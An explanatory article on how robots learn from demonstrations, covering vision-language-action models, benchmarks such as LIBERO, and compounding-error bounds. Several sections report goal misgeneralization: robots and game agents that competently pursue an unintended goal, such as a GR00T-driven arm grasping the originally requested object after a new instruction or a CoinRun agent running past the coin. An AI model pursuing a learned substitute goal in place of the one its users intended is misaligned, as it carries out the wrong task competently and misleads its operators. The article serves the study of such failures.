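# What robots trained on demonstrations learn as the goal, and when it misleads them

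## How robots are trained from demonstrations

In learning from demonstration, a person performs a task, a computer records it, and engineers train a robot's neural network to reproduce the person's actions. A robot trained this way can perform a task well even when it was asked to do a different one. Jiang, Cao and colleagues tested robots in six real-world scenes for *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026). They left every object in place and changed only the instruction, to name a different object within the robot's reach. A robot running NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 model completed the task with the newly requested object in 3.3% of trials and with the originally requested object in 90.8%.

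In those 90.8% of trials, the robot reached and grasped correctly. The problem comes from what the recordings contain and how the training procedure uses them.

### Demonstrations

Teleoperation is one of the oldest and most widely used ways to record a demonstration. A person uses a set of controls to steer a robot through the task while a computer logs the robot's state and camera images. Potter (2026) explains in *How to Train Your Robot* that a training example then pairs the state and images at one moment with the action the robot took next, often as a set of joint angles. The main advantage is that this data comes from the robot that will later act, so the robot can make every recorded motion. But the data is expensive, since each hour of it requires a robot and a person to operate it. The operator often cannot feel the object in the gripper, and according to Potter, only a fraction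 of what operators record is useful.

The recording doesn't include the operator's reasons. If the arm swings left, the recording contains the swing and the image that preceded it, but not whether the operator was reaching for the ketchup or for the object at the left edge of the table. The closest thing to a stated purpose is usually a short text label, such as "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket".

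People can also demonstrate a task with their own hands while wearing a camera. This is called egocentric human video, and software works out from it how the hands moved. For *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues collected 14 hours of this video across four household tasks. They tracked points on both hands in three dimensions and used the palm, middle finger and ring finger to define the position and orientation of an imaginary robot gripper. The gripper's movement became the action label. They found it hard to estimate how far a hand is open while it holds something, so the model learned when to open and close the gripper from robot data alone. Other groups use video without tracked hands and train on substitutes for the action, such as the paths of points across the image.

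### Behavioral cloning

Behavioral cloning turns these recordings into a policy, the function that maps what the robot observes, and any instruction, to actions. It is ordinary supervised learning. Write $D$ for the set of demonstrations, $o$ for an observation, $\ell$ for the instruction, $a$ for the action the demonstrator took, and $\pi_\theta$ for a policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$. Training looks for the parameters that solve

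$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(o,\ell,a)\sim D}\big[\mathcal{L}(\pi_\theta(o,\ell),\,a)\big].$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the predicted action is from the demonstrated one. It may be the absolute difference between the two, or the negative log of the probability the policy assigned to the demonstrated action. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over all recorded moments.

What people want from the robot looks different on paper. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, define success with a goal predicate $g$, a test that returns 1 when the world is in the desired state (the ketchup is in the basket) and 0 otherwise. The robot's real objective is then

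$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{s_t,a_t\sim\pi,\,\mu_0}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} g(s_t)\Big],$$

where $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, $\mu_0$ the distribution of starting states and $H$ the length of the run. Rewards this sparse make trial-and-error learning hard, so Liu and colleagues train with the cloning loss as a surrogate. Two things happen in the exchange. The average now runs over moments that the demonstrator reached, where before it ran over moments that the policy itself brings about. And $g$ has disappeared.

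In the cloning objective, the instruction is only an input that might help predict the action, so it doesn't make up for the loss of $g$, even though it seems to state the goal. Suppose that in every recording of a certain scene the operator picks up the ketchup, and the ketchup always stands at the back left. One policy could find the object that matches the word, another could go to the back left, and a third could recognize the scene and replay the usual motion. All three predict the same actions on every recorded frame, so they have the same loss, and the objective doesn't favor the first. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) reports that where a robot always did the same thing in a given scene, a model trained on the data will often ignore language there.

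More detailed labels don't change what the loss compares. Ai and colleagues, who work at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, also trained their model on failed and clumsy episodes. Plain cloning would teach a robot to repeat these, so they labeled the episodes with a speed and a quality score from 1 to 5, and marked mistakes. When the robot runs, its prompt specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. This works well and gives the policy more information, but the score is an input alongside the instruction, and the loss still compares the policy's actions with the recorded ones.

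### Inside a vision-language-action model

Most recent robots in this field run a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Engineers build one by adapting a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text, to output robot actions. One cycle of π0.7, a VLA with about 5 billion parameters, works as follows.

1. The cameras and joint sensors supply an observation. π0.7 accepts up to four camera views, each with a few frames of recent history, along with the positions of the joints. An image encoder converts the pictures into tokens, the lists of numbers that a transformer network processes, and the words of the instruction become tokens too.
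2. The tokens pass through the vision-language backbone, which accounts for 4 billion of the parameters. Its attention layers let tokens draw information from one another, so the token for "ketchup" can pick up information from the part of the image that shows the bottle.
3. A smaller network, the action head (Physical Intelligence uses the term "action expert"), reads the backbone's internal activations. It begins with random numbers and refines them in five passes into a plan of movement.
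4. That plan is an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that the model predicts at once. In π0.7 a chunk has 50 steps. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25, which at 50 steps a second takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds.
5. The cameras supply a new observation, and the cycle starts again.

The random numbers in the third step keep the network from averaging the different ways people do the same task. A network that must give a single best guess drifts toward that average, which may be a motion nobody made. Flow matching avoids this by training the network to move random noise gradually toward a plausible demonstrated motion. Different noise can lead to different motions. Other VLAs skip the noise and output actions as discrete tokens, much as a language model outputs words.

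Two older models from the same company appear repeatedly in the experiments on misdirected robots. *π0* (2024) describes a model with 3.3 billion parameters, 300 million of them in the action expert. Its successor, described in *π0.5* (2025), uses a backbone called PaliGemma and also predicts 50 actions at a time. In π0.5, information flows only from the backbone to the action expert. The action expert can therefore use the image, the instruction or both, in whatever mixture reduced the training loss.

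Training starts with pretraining, in which a network learns from a large mixed dataset before anyone has chosen a specific task for it. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller dataset for one robot or task. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service that lets customers upload their own recordings for fine-tuning. Co-training mixes different kinds of data in the same training run. For example, Kareer and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on equal parts human video and robot recordings.

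### Distribution shift and held-out error

A trained policy meets situations that its training data lacked, such as dimmer light, a bottle in a different place, or a new request from the user. Such differences from the training data are called distribution shift. The policy also causes some of this shift itself, because each slightly wrong action changes what the cameras show next, and such errors can grow.

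In most of machine learning, engineers check a model by measuring its error on data held back from training, but this check is weak for robots. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) saved many versions of each policy during training and ran them all in simulation. The version with the lowest error on held-out demonstrations performed 10% to 100% worse than the best version.

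A policy's error on held-out demonstrations can be a poor guide to how well it works on a real robot. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of policy on between 12 and 200 demonstrations to pick a green ball from between two red ones and drop it in a basket, then compared their held-out error with their success in 930 attempts on a real arm. More demonstrations lowered the error and raised the success rate, but between policies, lower error went with lower success. The policy with the lowest held-out error, a version of Diffusion Policy, succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts.

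In 96% of its attempts, the arm never left its resting position. Held-out demonstrations cannot reveal this fault, because the operator eventually moved in every demonstration. The recordings also began with a short idle stretch in which the correct prediction is to stay still, so a policy that never moves scores well on those frames. When Cowling cut the idle stretch out of the training data, success rose from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70. Lighting also played a part, because the room was dimmer during the tests than during the recordings. In a brighter room, the original policy started moving in 16 of 50 attempts, compared with 2 of 50 for the same trained networks in dim light.

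Some of the reversed ranking comes from how the errors were measured. Cowling scored Diffusion Policy on 24 steps into the future and another policy on 100, and errors grow as predictions reach further ahead. π0.5 and a smaller VLA, SmolVLA, can be compared fairly because both were scored over 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, their held-out errors were nearly equal (5.11 and 4.98), yet π0.5 succeeded in 73% of attempts and SmolVLA in 38%. Counting only attempts in which the arm started, their success rates were also close, at 73% and 71%. So held-out error did track how well these policies performed once the arm had started. These results come from one task on one inexpensive arm in one laboratory, so the exact rates shouldn't be expected to carry over. The reason the check failed applies more widely, because no set of successful demonstrations includes an arm that never starts.

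An arm that sits still is at least easy to notice. Held-out error also fails to reveal a robot that takes the wrong object, but for a different reason. Engineers usually draw the held-out demonstrations from the same pool as the training demonstrations. If the ketchup scene always came with the ketchup instruction in that pool, it does so in the held-out demonstrations too, and a policy that ignores the word "ketchup" will predict those actions as accurately as one that uses it.

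### The LIBERO benchmark

Tests on real robots are slow because someone has to reset the table after every attempt, so much of the evidence on what policies learn comes from simulation. The most common benchmark is LIBERO, which Liu and colleagues built to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next. It has 130 tasks for a simulated arm, each with a written instruction and 50 demonstrations by expert teleoperators. Observations come from a fixed camera, a camera on the wrist and the arm's own sensors. Each action is a set of seven numbers that control how the gripper moves, rotates and opens.

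The simulator tracks the position of every object, so it can evaluate the goal predicate directly. It ends the run once all the conditions, such as *In(ketchup, basket)*, hold. Researchers mostly use four suites of ten tasks each. The example instructions below follow the lists in *Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2025).

| Suite | What differs between its tasks | Example |
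|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | Where the right one of two identical bowls stands | Put the black bowl next to the ramekin on the plate |
| LIBERO-Object | Which object goes into the basket | Put the ketchup in the basket |
| LIBERO-Goal | What to do with the same objects in the same layout | Put the bowl on the stove, or turn on the stove |
| LIBERO-Long | Longer jobs with several stages | Put two mugs on two different plates |

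The last suite is part of a larger set of 100 tasks, LIBERO-100; the other 90 are shorter and serve mainly as pretraining data.

The four current policies that Jiang and colleagues tested succeeded in 92% to 100% of runs on these suites when given the original instructions. A high score is stronger evidence of instruction following on some suites than on others. In LIBERO-Object, each of the ten tasks has its own arrangement of groceries, so a policy can infer from the image alone which item the demonstrators picked up and score close to 100% without using the instruction. In LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks start from the same layout, so a policy needs the instruction to determine which task to do.

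## What it means for a trained robot to have the wrong goal

If a policy scores well on LIBERO-Object by recognizing each arrangement of groceries, it will competently carry out the wrong task when someone asks for a different item in a familiar arrangement. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means competent behavior in a new situation that serves a goal other than the intended one.

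### The coin at the end of the level

The first clear demonstrations came from video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, where a program acts by trial and error and training strengthens whatever behavior earned reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The agents practiced on 100,000 different levels, too many for a few memorized routes to be enough, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

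Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places that the character could reach. The trained agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The agent was rewarded only for reaching coins, but in every training level "go right" had earned exactly the same reward as "reach the coin". The CoinRun agent scored poorly on a correct reward, which distinguishes goal misgeneralization from cases where an agent scores highly by exploiting a flawed reward.

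Langosco and colleagues also varied the share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. A share of just 2% greatly reduced the problem, and larger shares reduced it further. They also worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would reach it by accident. Agents trained only with the coin at the far right reached it more often than that, so the coin still had some influence on where they went.

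### Capability failures and other misses

In the same runs, agents that died or got stuck were counted separately. These are capability failures, in which the agent does nothing competent toward any goal. The robot equivalent is an arm that drops an object or, as in Cowling's laboratory, never leaves its resting position. The GR00T robot that kept picking up the originally requested object did not have a capability failure.

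A success rate counts a failure the same way whether the robot lacked the skill or pursued the wrong goal. To tell which happened, an engineer has to note what the robot did instead of the task. The distinction matters for training because more practice at grasping may help an arm that drops the cup, but it will only make an arm that goes to the wrong cup better at grasping that cup. Langosco and colleagues argue that a wrong goal may be more dangerous than a lack of skill, because an incompetent agent causes accidents, while a competent one with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad situations. A robot can also have both faults, as when it reaches for the wrong bottle and drops it.

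Some failures to do what an engineer wanted fit neither description. In *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling*, Nishi, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a network on demonstrated paths to plan routes through a simulated maze. They consider an engineer who chose the demonstrations so that path lengths, and hence the power a robot would use, would follow a particular distribution. The planner learned to solve the maze, but its paths were longer overall than those in the training data. They trace the extra length to slight detours, which each barely raise the training loss but add up. The planner reaches the right place, and no rival goal explains the extra length. It fails to reproduce the distribution of path lengths, a property of the whole dataset that the loss doesn't measure.

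Unlike the agent in CoinRun, a cloned robot never receives reward, but it can still learn the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines this failure for learning algorithms in general. It occurs when a learned program competently pursues an undesired goal even though the designer's specification was correct. One of the paper's examples is Gopher, a language model that learned a task from a few worked examples in its prompt. The task sometimes required Gopher to ask for information before evaluating an expression, but Gopher also asked questions whose answers it didn't need.

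This failure can occur whenever a system learns from a limited set of cases and two goals would lead to the same behavior in those cases. Behavioral cloning easily meets both conditions. Langosco and colleagues chose reinforcement learning partly because skill and aim are hard to separate in ordinary supervised learning, where a network may only label pictures. A robot trained by behavioral cloning also learns through supervised learning, but it moves through a world, so an observer can see where it is heading and how well it gets there.

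### Why demonstrations leave the goal open

The case for expecting this trouble in cloned robots has three premises:

1. Demonstrations fix a policy's behavior only in the situations where people gave them.
2. More than one goal fits the behavior in those situations.
3. Which of the fitting goals the policy ends up serving depends on which is easiest to learn.

Demonstrations have limited influence on what a robot does in situations that weren't recorded, because the cloning loss scores a policy only on the recorded moments. Networks tend to act similarly in similar scenes, so in practice the recordings do affect behavior somewhat outside those moments. But that effect depends on which scenes the network treats as similar, which the loss doesn't determine.

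The claim that several goals fit the same behavior has the firmest support, which comes from inverse reinforcement learning. Methods in this field use behavior to infer a reward function, a rule that gives every situation and action a score. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized the set of all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes the function that gives everything a score of zero, because it makes all behavior equally good.

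Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling a reward or adding a constant to it leaves the best behavior unchanged. It is harmful when two rewards favor the same behavior in every environment the observer has seen but different behavior in some other environment. An observer can resolve this harmful ambiguity by watching an optimal demonstrator in sufficiently varied environments.

People aren't optimal, though, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how much depends on assuming that they are. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward into behavior and contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the person's behavior $\pi$ perfectly knows only that

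$$p(R)=\pi.$$

For any $R$ whatever, some planner satisfies this equation. One that outputs $\pi$ regardless of the reward will do.

Their main result is that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. Any planner and reward that fit $\pi$ are enough to compute it, so no such pair can be much simpler than $\pi$. But some absurd pairs are hardly more complicated than $\pi$, such as a reward of zero combined with the planner that ignores rewards. Flipping the sign of the reward and reversing the planner also gives a pair about as simple as the original. This reversed pair would describe a person who wants coffee and makes it well as someone who wants to avoid coffee but is very bad at avoiding it.

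This extreme result is less worrying in a kitchen than it sounds, because it applies to an observer who assumes nothing about the demonstrator's competence, and people who record demonstrations can usually do the task. Assuming that they meant to do what they did rules out the absurd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann think some such assumption is unavoidable, and that an observer can't get it from behavior alone. But even if the demonstrator is perfectly competent, an observer can't choose between goals that agree in every recorded scene. Behavioral cloning doesn't look for a reward function, but it learns from the same recordings, which don't contain the information needed to distinguish these goals.

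When a system learns a substitute for the intended goal, Langosco and colleagues expect the substitute to be the easier of the two to learn. It may depend on simpler features of the image, or it may bring reward more often during the task. "Go right" seems to have been easier to learn than "find the coin".

The evidence on ease of learning is mixed. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular color and shape in mazes. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first. The agents' choices depended more on shape than on color. In an earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, color mattered more. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line was given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal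 line, and it went to the gem 89% of the time.

So cues have no fixed ranking from easy to hard. The order depends on the images and the network's training history. Brown and Young found, for example, that goals learned in one round of training persisted through a second round with a different goal. It would also be circular to call a cue easier just because it won. Brown and Young avoid this with a model that has only a few parameters and predicts an agent's choices from its sequence of training goals. The model also predicted choices for kinds of sequence on which they hadn't fitted it. These were small networks in simple mazes, and for a VLA the surest way to find out which cue won is to test it.

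### A cup beside a bowl

*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez et al., 2025), a paper on letting teachers mark the objects that matter, describes a simple case. A person teaches a robot arm to pick up a coffee cup, and in every demonstration a bowl happens to stand to the left of the cup.

To put numbers on it, measure positions along the counter in centimeters, with the cup at $c$ and the bowl at $b$. The cup's position varies between 30 and 80 from one demonstration to the next, and the bowl always stands 20 cm to its left, so $b=c-20$. The teacher reaches to $x=c$. A robot could match this by going to the cup, $x=c$, or by going to the spot beside the bowl, $x=b+20$. It could also use any mixture of the two:

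$$x=\lambda c+(1-\lambda)(b+20).$$

Since $b+20$ equals $c$ in every demonstration, every value of $\lambda$ fits the data with zero error. A thousand more demonstrations with the bowl in its usual place wouldn't narrow the range of possible values.

Dai and colleagues prove the general version for linear policies. Let $Z$ be a table with one row of observations for each demonstrated moment, and let $W^*$ be the weights that reproduce the teacher's actions for the right reason. If some of the observations always move together, there are nonzero weights $V$ for which $ZV=0$. Then

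$$Z(W^*+V)=ZW^*,$$

and the robot may learn $W^*+V$ just as well as $W^*$. In the kitchen, $V$ can be any multiple of the weights that compute $c-b-20$, which is zero in every demonstration. Once the bowl moves independently of the cup, $c-b-20$ is no longer zero and the two sets of weights produce different actions.

The proof holds only if the cues coincide in every recording. If the bowl had stood somewhere else even once, only $\lambda=1$ would fit every recording perfectly, and the goal the robot learns would then depend on how much that one recording counts in training.

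The two goals make these predictions about where the hand will go:

| Test scene | Cup | Bowl | "Go to the cup" | "Go to the spot beside the bowl" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same layout as a demonstration | 50 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Cup and bowl move together | 70 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| Only the bowl moves | 50 | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Only the cup moves | 70 | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| No bowl | 50 | none | 50 | No prediction |

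Moving the cup and bowl together makes the robot reach a different place but reveals nothing about its goal. Taking the bowl away is more informative. Dai and colleagues report that robots trained with existing methods could learn to focus on the bowl and then fail to make coffee without it. But a robot that has lost the cue it relied on may do anything, so the result can look like a capability failure.

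In the useful scenes, only the bowl or only the cup moves. Each object is somewhere it was in a demonstration, and only the combination is new, so if the hand goes to 30 when the cup is at 50, an unfamiliar cup position can't be the reason. This is a crossed test, which recombines cues that always went together in training to show which one the policy follows. Jiang and colleagues ran one on VLAs by keeping the scene and changing the instruction.

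A crossed test has to record where the hand went, because the success rate alone would not show what goal the robot learned. With $\lambda=0.5$, for example, the hand would go to 40 and close on empty counter between the two predicted spots. Someone who recorded only "missed the cup" might conclude that the robot was bad at grasping.

A crossed test also separates only the goals that its designer thought to separate. Moving the coin in CoinRun ruled out "reach the coin", but the agent might have been heading either rightward or for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it got that far. Their training method also uses a second network that estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimate was highest just before the wall, so the two networks had learned different substitutes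 for the coin in a single training run.

### When the separating cases are rare

Real demonstrations usually vary more than the ones in the kitchen example, because somebody will have moved the bowl now and then. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that a few such recordings may not be enough to determine which goal the robot learns.

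Their setting is reinforcement learning with a score between 0 and 1. Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of training levels separates the true goal from a substitute, and that in all the others the best way to pursue the substitute is also a best way to pursue the true goal. Write $V^*$ for the best achievable average score. A policy that pursues the substitute everywhere loses nothing on the levels that don't separate the goals. On the levels that do, it can lose at most the whole score of 1. Its average score $V$ therefore satisfies

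$$V \ge V^*-\alpha.$$

If the right and wrong goals call for different behavior in 1% of training levels, and the best possible average score is 1, a policy with the wrong goal still averages at least 0.99. Training never reaches the exact optimum, so a policy that comes within 0.01 of the best score may be accepted as fully trained even though it has the wrong goal. If the robot later meets only situations where the goals conflict, the same policy could lose nearly all of its score.

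The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to prevent most of the misgeneralization, although an agent with the wrong goal would have lost at most 2% of the maximum score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured what share of levels had to break the usual pattern to prevent misgeneralization in three maze games. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in a corner, and ordinary training went wrong until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of levels. The threshold was also about 10% in a game with keys and chests. In the third game, where the misleading cue was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough.

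Abdel Sadek and colleagues also analyze a different training objective, minimax regret. Regret is the gap between a policy's score on a level and the best possible score there. During training, an adversary keeps choosing the levels on which the current policy has the most regret. If the policy ignores the cheese and runs to the corner, the adversary chooses levels with the cheese elsewhere, so these levels stop being rare. The researchers prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum for this objective also scores within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels.

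Existing approximations fall short of the theorem's guarantee. All the versions tested found the cheese when only 1% of training levels were separating levels. But in the game with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because it had to estimate the best possible score from past attempts, and high scores rarely occurred by chance.

A cloning loss is also an average, so rare cases can have little effect on it. Suppose the cup stands at 50 and the bowl at 10 in one of 100 demonstrations. A policy that goes to the spot beside the bowl is wrong by 20 cm in that demonstration and right in the rest, for an average error of 0.2 cm. If the teacher's own reaches vary by half a centimeter, that average is hard to notice. The exact bound doesn't apply here, because a cloning loss needn't have a maximum. The choice of loss also affects how easily a rare case goes unnoticed. With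 squared errors, the same demonstration contributes 4 cm² to the average, far more than the 0.25 cm² from the teacher's variation.

Minimax regret training can't be done with only a fixed set of recordings. It needs a simulator, or something similar, that can produce the separating scenes, and a reward that is correct in them. With cloning, a person has to set up those scenes and demonstrate the task in them.

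### Whether a cloned policy has goals at all

One could object that the cloned network has no goal at all, right or wrong. Nobody gave it a description of a desired outcome or a procedure for comparing outcomes. A robot that reaches beside the bowl may only be producing a stored response to a scene that resembles its recordings. If so, the network works like a lookup table, and calling its error a "wrong goal" attributes a purpose to it that it doesn't have.

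The definitions of goal misgeneralization avoid this problem by referring only to behavior. Shah and colleagues don't require an inner goal or anything like a desire. Langosco and colleagues use the term "behavioral objective" for the reward that a policy appears to optimize, and point out that the failure can occur in a system that doesn't optimize anything internally. On this reading, "its goal is the spot beside the bowl" is a prediction about where the hand will go in scenes nobody has tried yet.

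But a behavioral definition can be too broad. For any policy, Armstrong and Mindermann can construct a reward that equals 1 for whatever action the policy takes and 0 for every other action. By that standard, even Cowling's motionless arm was pursuing its goal perfectly. If every policy has a goal in this sense, we learn nothing about a robot from being told that it has one.

Langosco and colleagues guard against this by comparing two explanations of the path $\tau$ that a policy takes. One treats the policy as an agent heading for some goal $R$. The other treats it as a device $d$ with a fixed response to each observation, which is close to what the objection has in mind. Each explanation assigns the path a probability, averaged over a list of candidates chosen in advance with weights $\eta$:

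$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

A policy counts as misgeneralizing its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$. Langosco and colleagues tried the calculation on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths they had constructed to imitate each kind of failure. The probability that an agent had produced the path was 0.9999 for paths that led straight to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random unless they happened to cross a memorized route. The candidate goals were all of the form "reach this square", which excluded rewards tailored to a single policy. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

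Trained networks also provide some evidence. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for how strongly an agent preferred it, fitted the scores to some of the agent's choices, and used them to predict the rest. In about 90% of cases, the scores correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would choose more often. If the choices were unrelated responses, a single score per object wouldn't predict them so well. But these agents had learned by reinforcement, so the figure may not hold for cloned robots.

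With a real arm, an engineer can make a rougher version of the comparison by moving the bowl, then starting the arm from several different postures or putting a box in its usual path. If the hand still reaches the spot beside the bowl, that spot predicts its movements better than a list of stored motions would. If the arm repeats its usual motion and ends up over bare counter, the objection is correct for that policy, which has memorized a route and whose misses are capability failures.

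## Small errors that grow as the robot acts

A policy that has learned the right goal can still miss the cup because of compounding error, the growth of small errors as the robot acts. Suppose its first action leaves the hand 2 mm too far to the left, slightly outside the positions in the demonstrations. The policy is less accurate there, so its next action is likely to be worse, and the hand keeps drifting further from the demonstrated positions.

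### A bound that grows with the square of time

Ross and Bagnell published the best-known estimate of the damage from these errors in 2010, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) restates it. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps and each step receives a penalty from 0 (all is well) to 1 (complete failure). Let $e_t$ be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator at step $t$, in the states the demonstrator reaches, and let $e$ be the average of $e_t$ over the $T$ steps.

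Until the policy makes a mistake, it stays in states that the demonstrator also reaches. The probability that its first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $e_t$. After that mistake the training data guarantee nothing, so in the worst case every remaining step costs 1. There are $T-t+1$ of them, counting step $t$ itself. Adding up the possibilities gives

$$\text{extra cost}\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t\;=\;eT^2.$$

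With $e=0.001$ and $T=100$, which is two seconds of movement for π0.7, the bound is 10 units of cost out of a possible 100. If each mistake added one unit and did no further harm, the expected total would be $eT$, or 0.1. The expected total reaches 10 only if all the risk of a mistake falls on the first step. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, it is about 5.

Ross and Bagnell also found a problem with only three states in which the growth is quadratic, so the quadratic bound can't be improved in general. But the bound is for the case where one mistake ruins the rest of the run. If the demonstrator could quickly correct a mistake, and also labels the states that the robot reaches, as in the method called DAgger, the total error can grow in proportion to $T$ instead.

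### Why discrete actions are the milder case

When a policy chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as moves on a chessboard, even plain cloning can often avoid the quadratic growth. Foster and colleagues analyze cloning with the log loss, which is the negative log of each demonstrated action's probability. The probability of a whole demonstration is the product of the probabilities of its actions, so the sum of the log losses scores the run as a whole. Suppose that the demonstrator is deterministic and that training chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of policies that includes the demonstrator's own. With $n$ demonstrations, the expected shortfall is then at most proportional to

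$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n},$$

where $R$ is the most that a run can earn. The number of steps doesn't appear. If a robot earns one point for finishing, a task of 1,000 steps needs no more demonstrations than a task of 100 steps, as long as the set of candidate policies is no larger. If every step can earn a point, $R$ equals $T$ and the growth is linear. Quadratic growth returns if training has to learn a separate policy for every step.

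This argument works only if the policy chooses exactly the demonstrator's action most of the time. A chess program can do that, but an arm that should move to 50 cm will move to 50.01 or 49.98. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives the example of learning a function of bounded steepness from $n$ noiseless examples. The learned function can come within about $1/n$ of the right values and still, in the worst case, be exactly right with probability zero. Then $e=1$, and the quadratic bound becomes $T^2$. Since a run's total loss can't exceed $T$, the bound provides no information.

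Some VLAs output actions as discrete tokens, and rounding each action to the nearest token adds its own small error at every step. Cao and Xie (2026) prove in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that the performance lost to rounding grows only polynomially with the length of the run if the physical system is stable and the policy meets a smoothness condition. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that without conditions like these, rounding errors can grow exponentially.

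Errors don't always grow when a robot's actions are continuous. Foster and colleagues cloned an expert that controlled a simulated walking robot with continuous actions, and the gap between imitator and expert didn't widen in longer runs. Simchowitz and colleagues' results describe what can happen in the worst case.

### Exponential growth in a stable system

They study a system whose state $x_t$ and action $u_t$ are lists of continuous numbers, and whose next state is $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t)$. A training algorithm receives $n$ recordings of a demonstrator, each $T$ steps long. It has no access to $f$, and it can't try out actions on the system or get more recordings from the demonstrator.

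Everything else about the problem looks favorable. The demonstrator is deterministic and noiseless, and both the demonstrator's policy and $f$ are smooth, meaning that small changes in the state lead to small and gradual changes in the response. The system is also stable in a strong sense. Take two runs that differ in their starting states and actions. For some constants $C\ge 1$ and $\rho<1$, the distance between them satisfies

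$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\|\le C\rho^{t}\|x_1-x'_1\|+\sum_{k=1}^{t}C\rho^{t-k}\|u_k-u'_k\|.$$

The effect of any disturbance dies away with the powers of $\rho$. With $\rho=0.9$, about a third of it is left after ten steps. This holds both when nobody steers the system and when the demonstrator does.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that cloning can still go badly wrong. They construct a family of such problems in which an algorithm can bring the error on the demonstrator's states down to some small $\varepsilon_n$, up to a constant factor. But for any algorithm that returns smooth, deterministic policies, the family contains a problem on which the error while acting is at least proportional to

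$$\min\{1.05^{T}\varepsilon_n,\;1/(ML^2)\},$$

where $L$ and $M$ limit how steep and how sharply curved the policy's response may be. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200. The growth stops only at the ceiling $1/(ML^2)$. Adding random noise to the actions doesn't help if the noise is the same in every state. Neither does replacing cloning with inverse reinforcement learning, or with reinforcement learning on the recordings, because the result depends only on the kind of policy that comes out.

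The reason is that a policy reacts to its own errors, and the demonstrations may not show which reaction is right. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a system that has a single number as its state:

$$x_{t+1}=\xi\rho\,x_t+u_t.$$

Here $x$ is the distance from the correct path. Take $\rho=1.1$, and let $\xi$ be either $+1$ or $-1$. The demonstrator knows the sign of $\xi$ but never leaves the path, so the recordings contain only $x=0$ and $u=0$ for either sign. A smooth policy that copies them will respond to a small deviation with approximately $u=kx$, for some number $k$. Each step then multiplies the deviation by $1.1+k$ if $\xi=+1$ and by $k-1.1$ if $\xi=-1$.

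If the sign is positive, $k=-1.1$ removes the deviation in one step. If the sign is negative, it multiplies the deviation by $-2.2$ at every step, and a 0.01 mm error grows to 2.7 cm after ten steps. With $k=0$, the deviation grows by 10% per step in both cases. No value of $k$ brings both factors below 1.1 in size.

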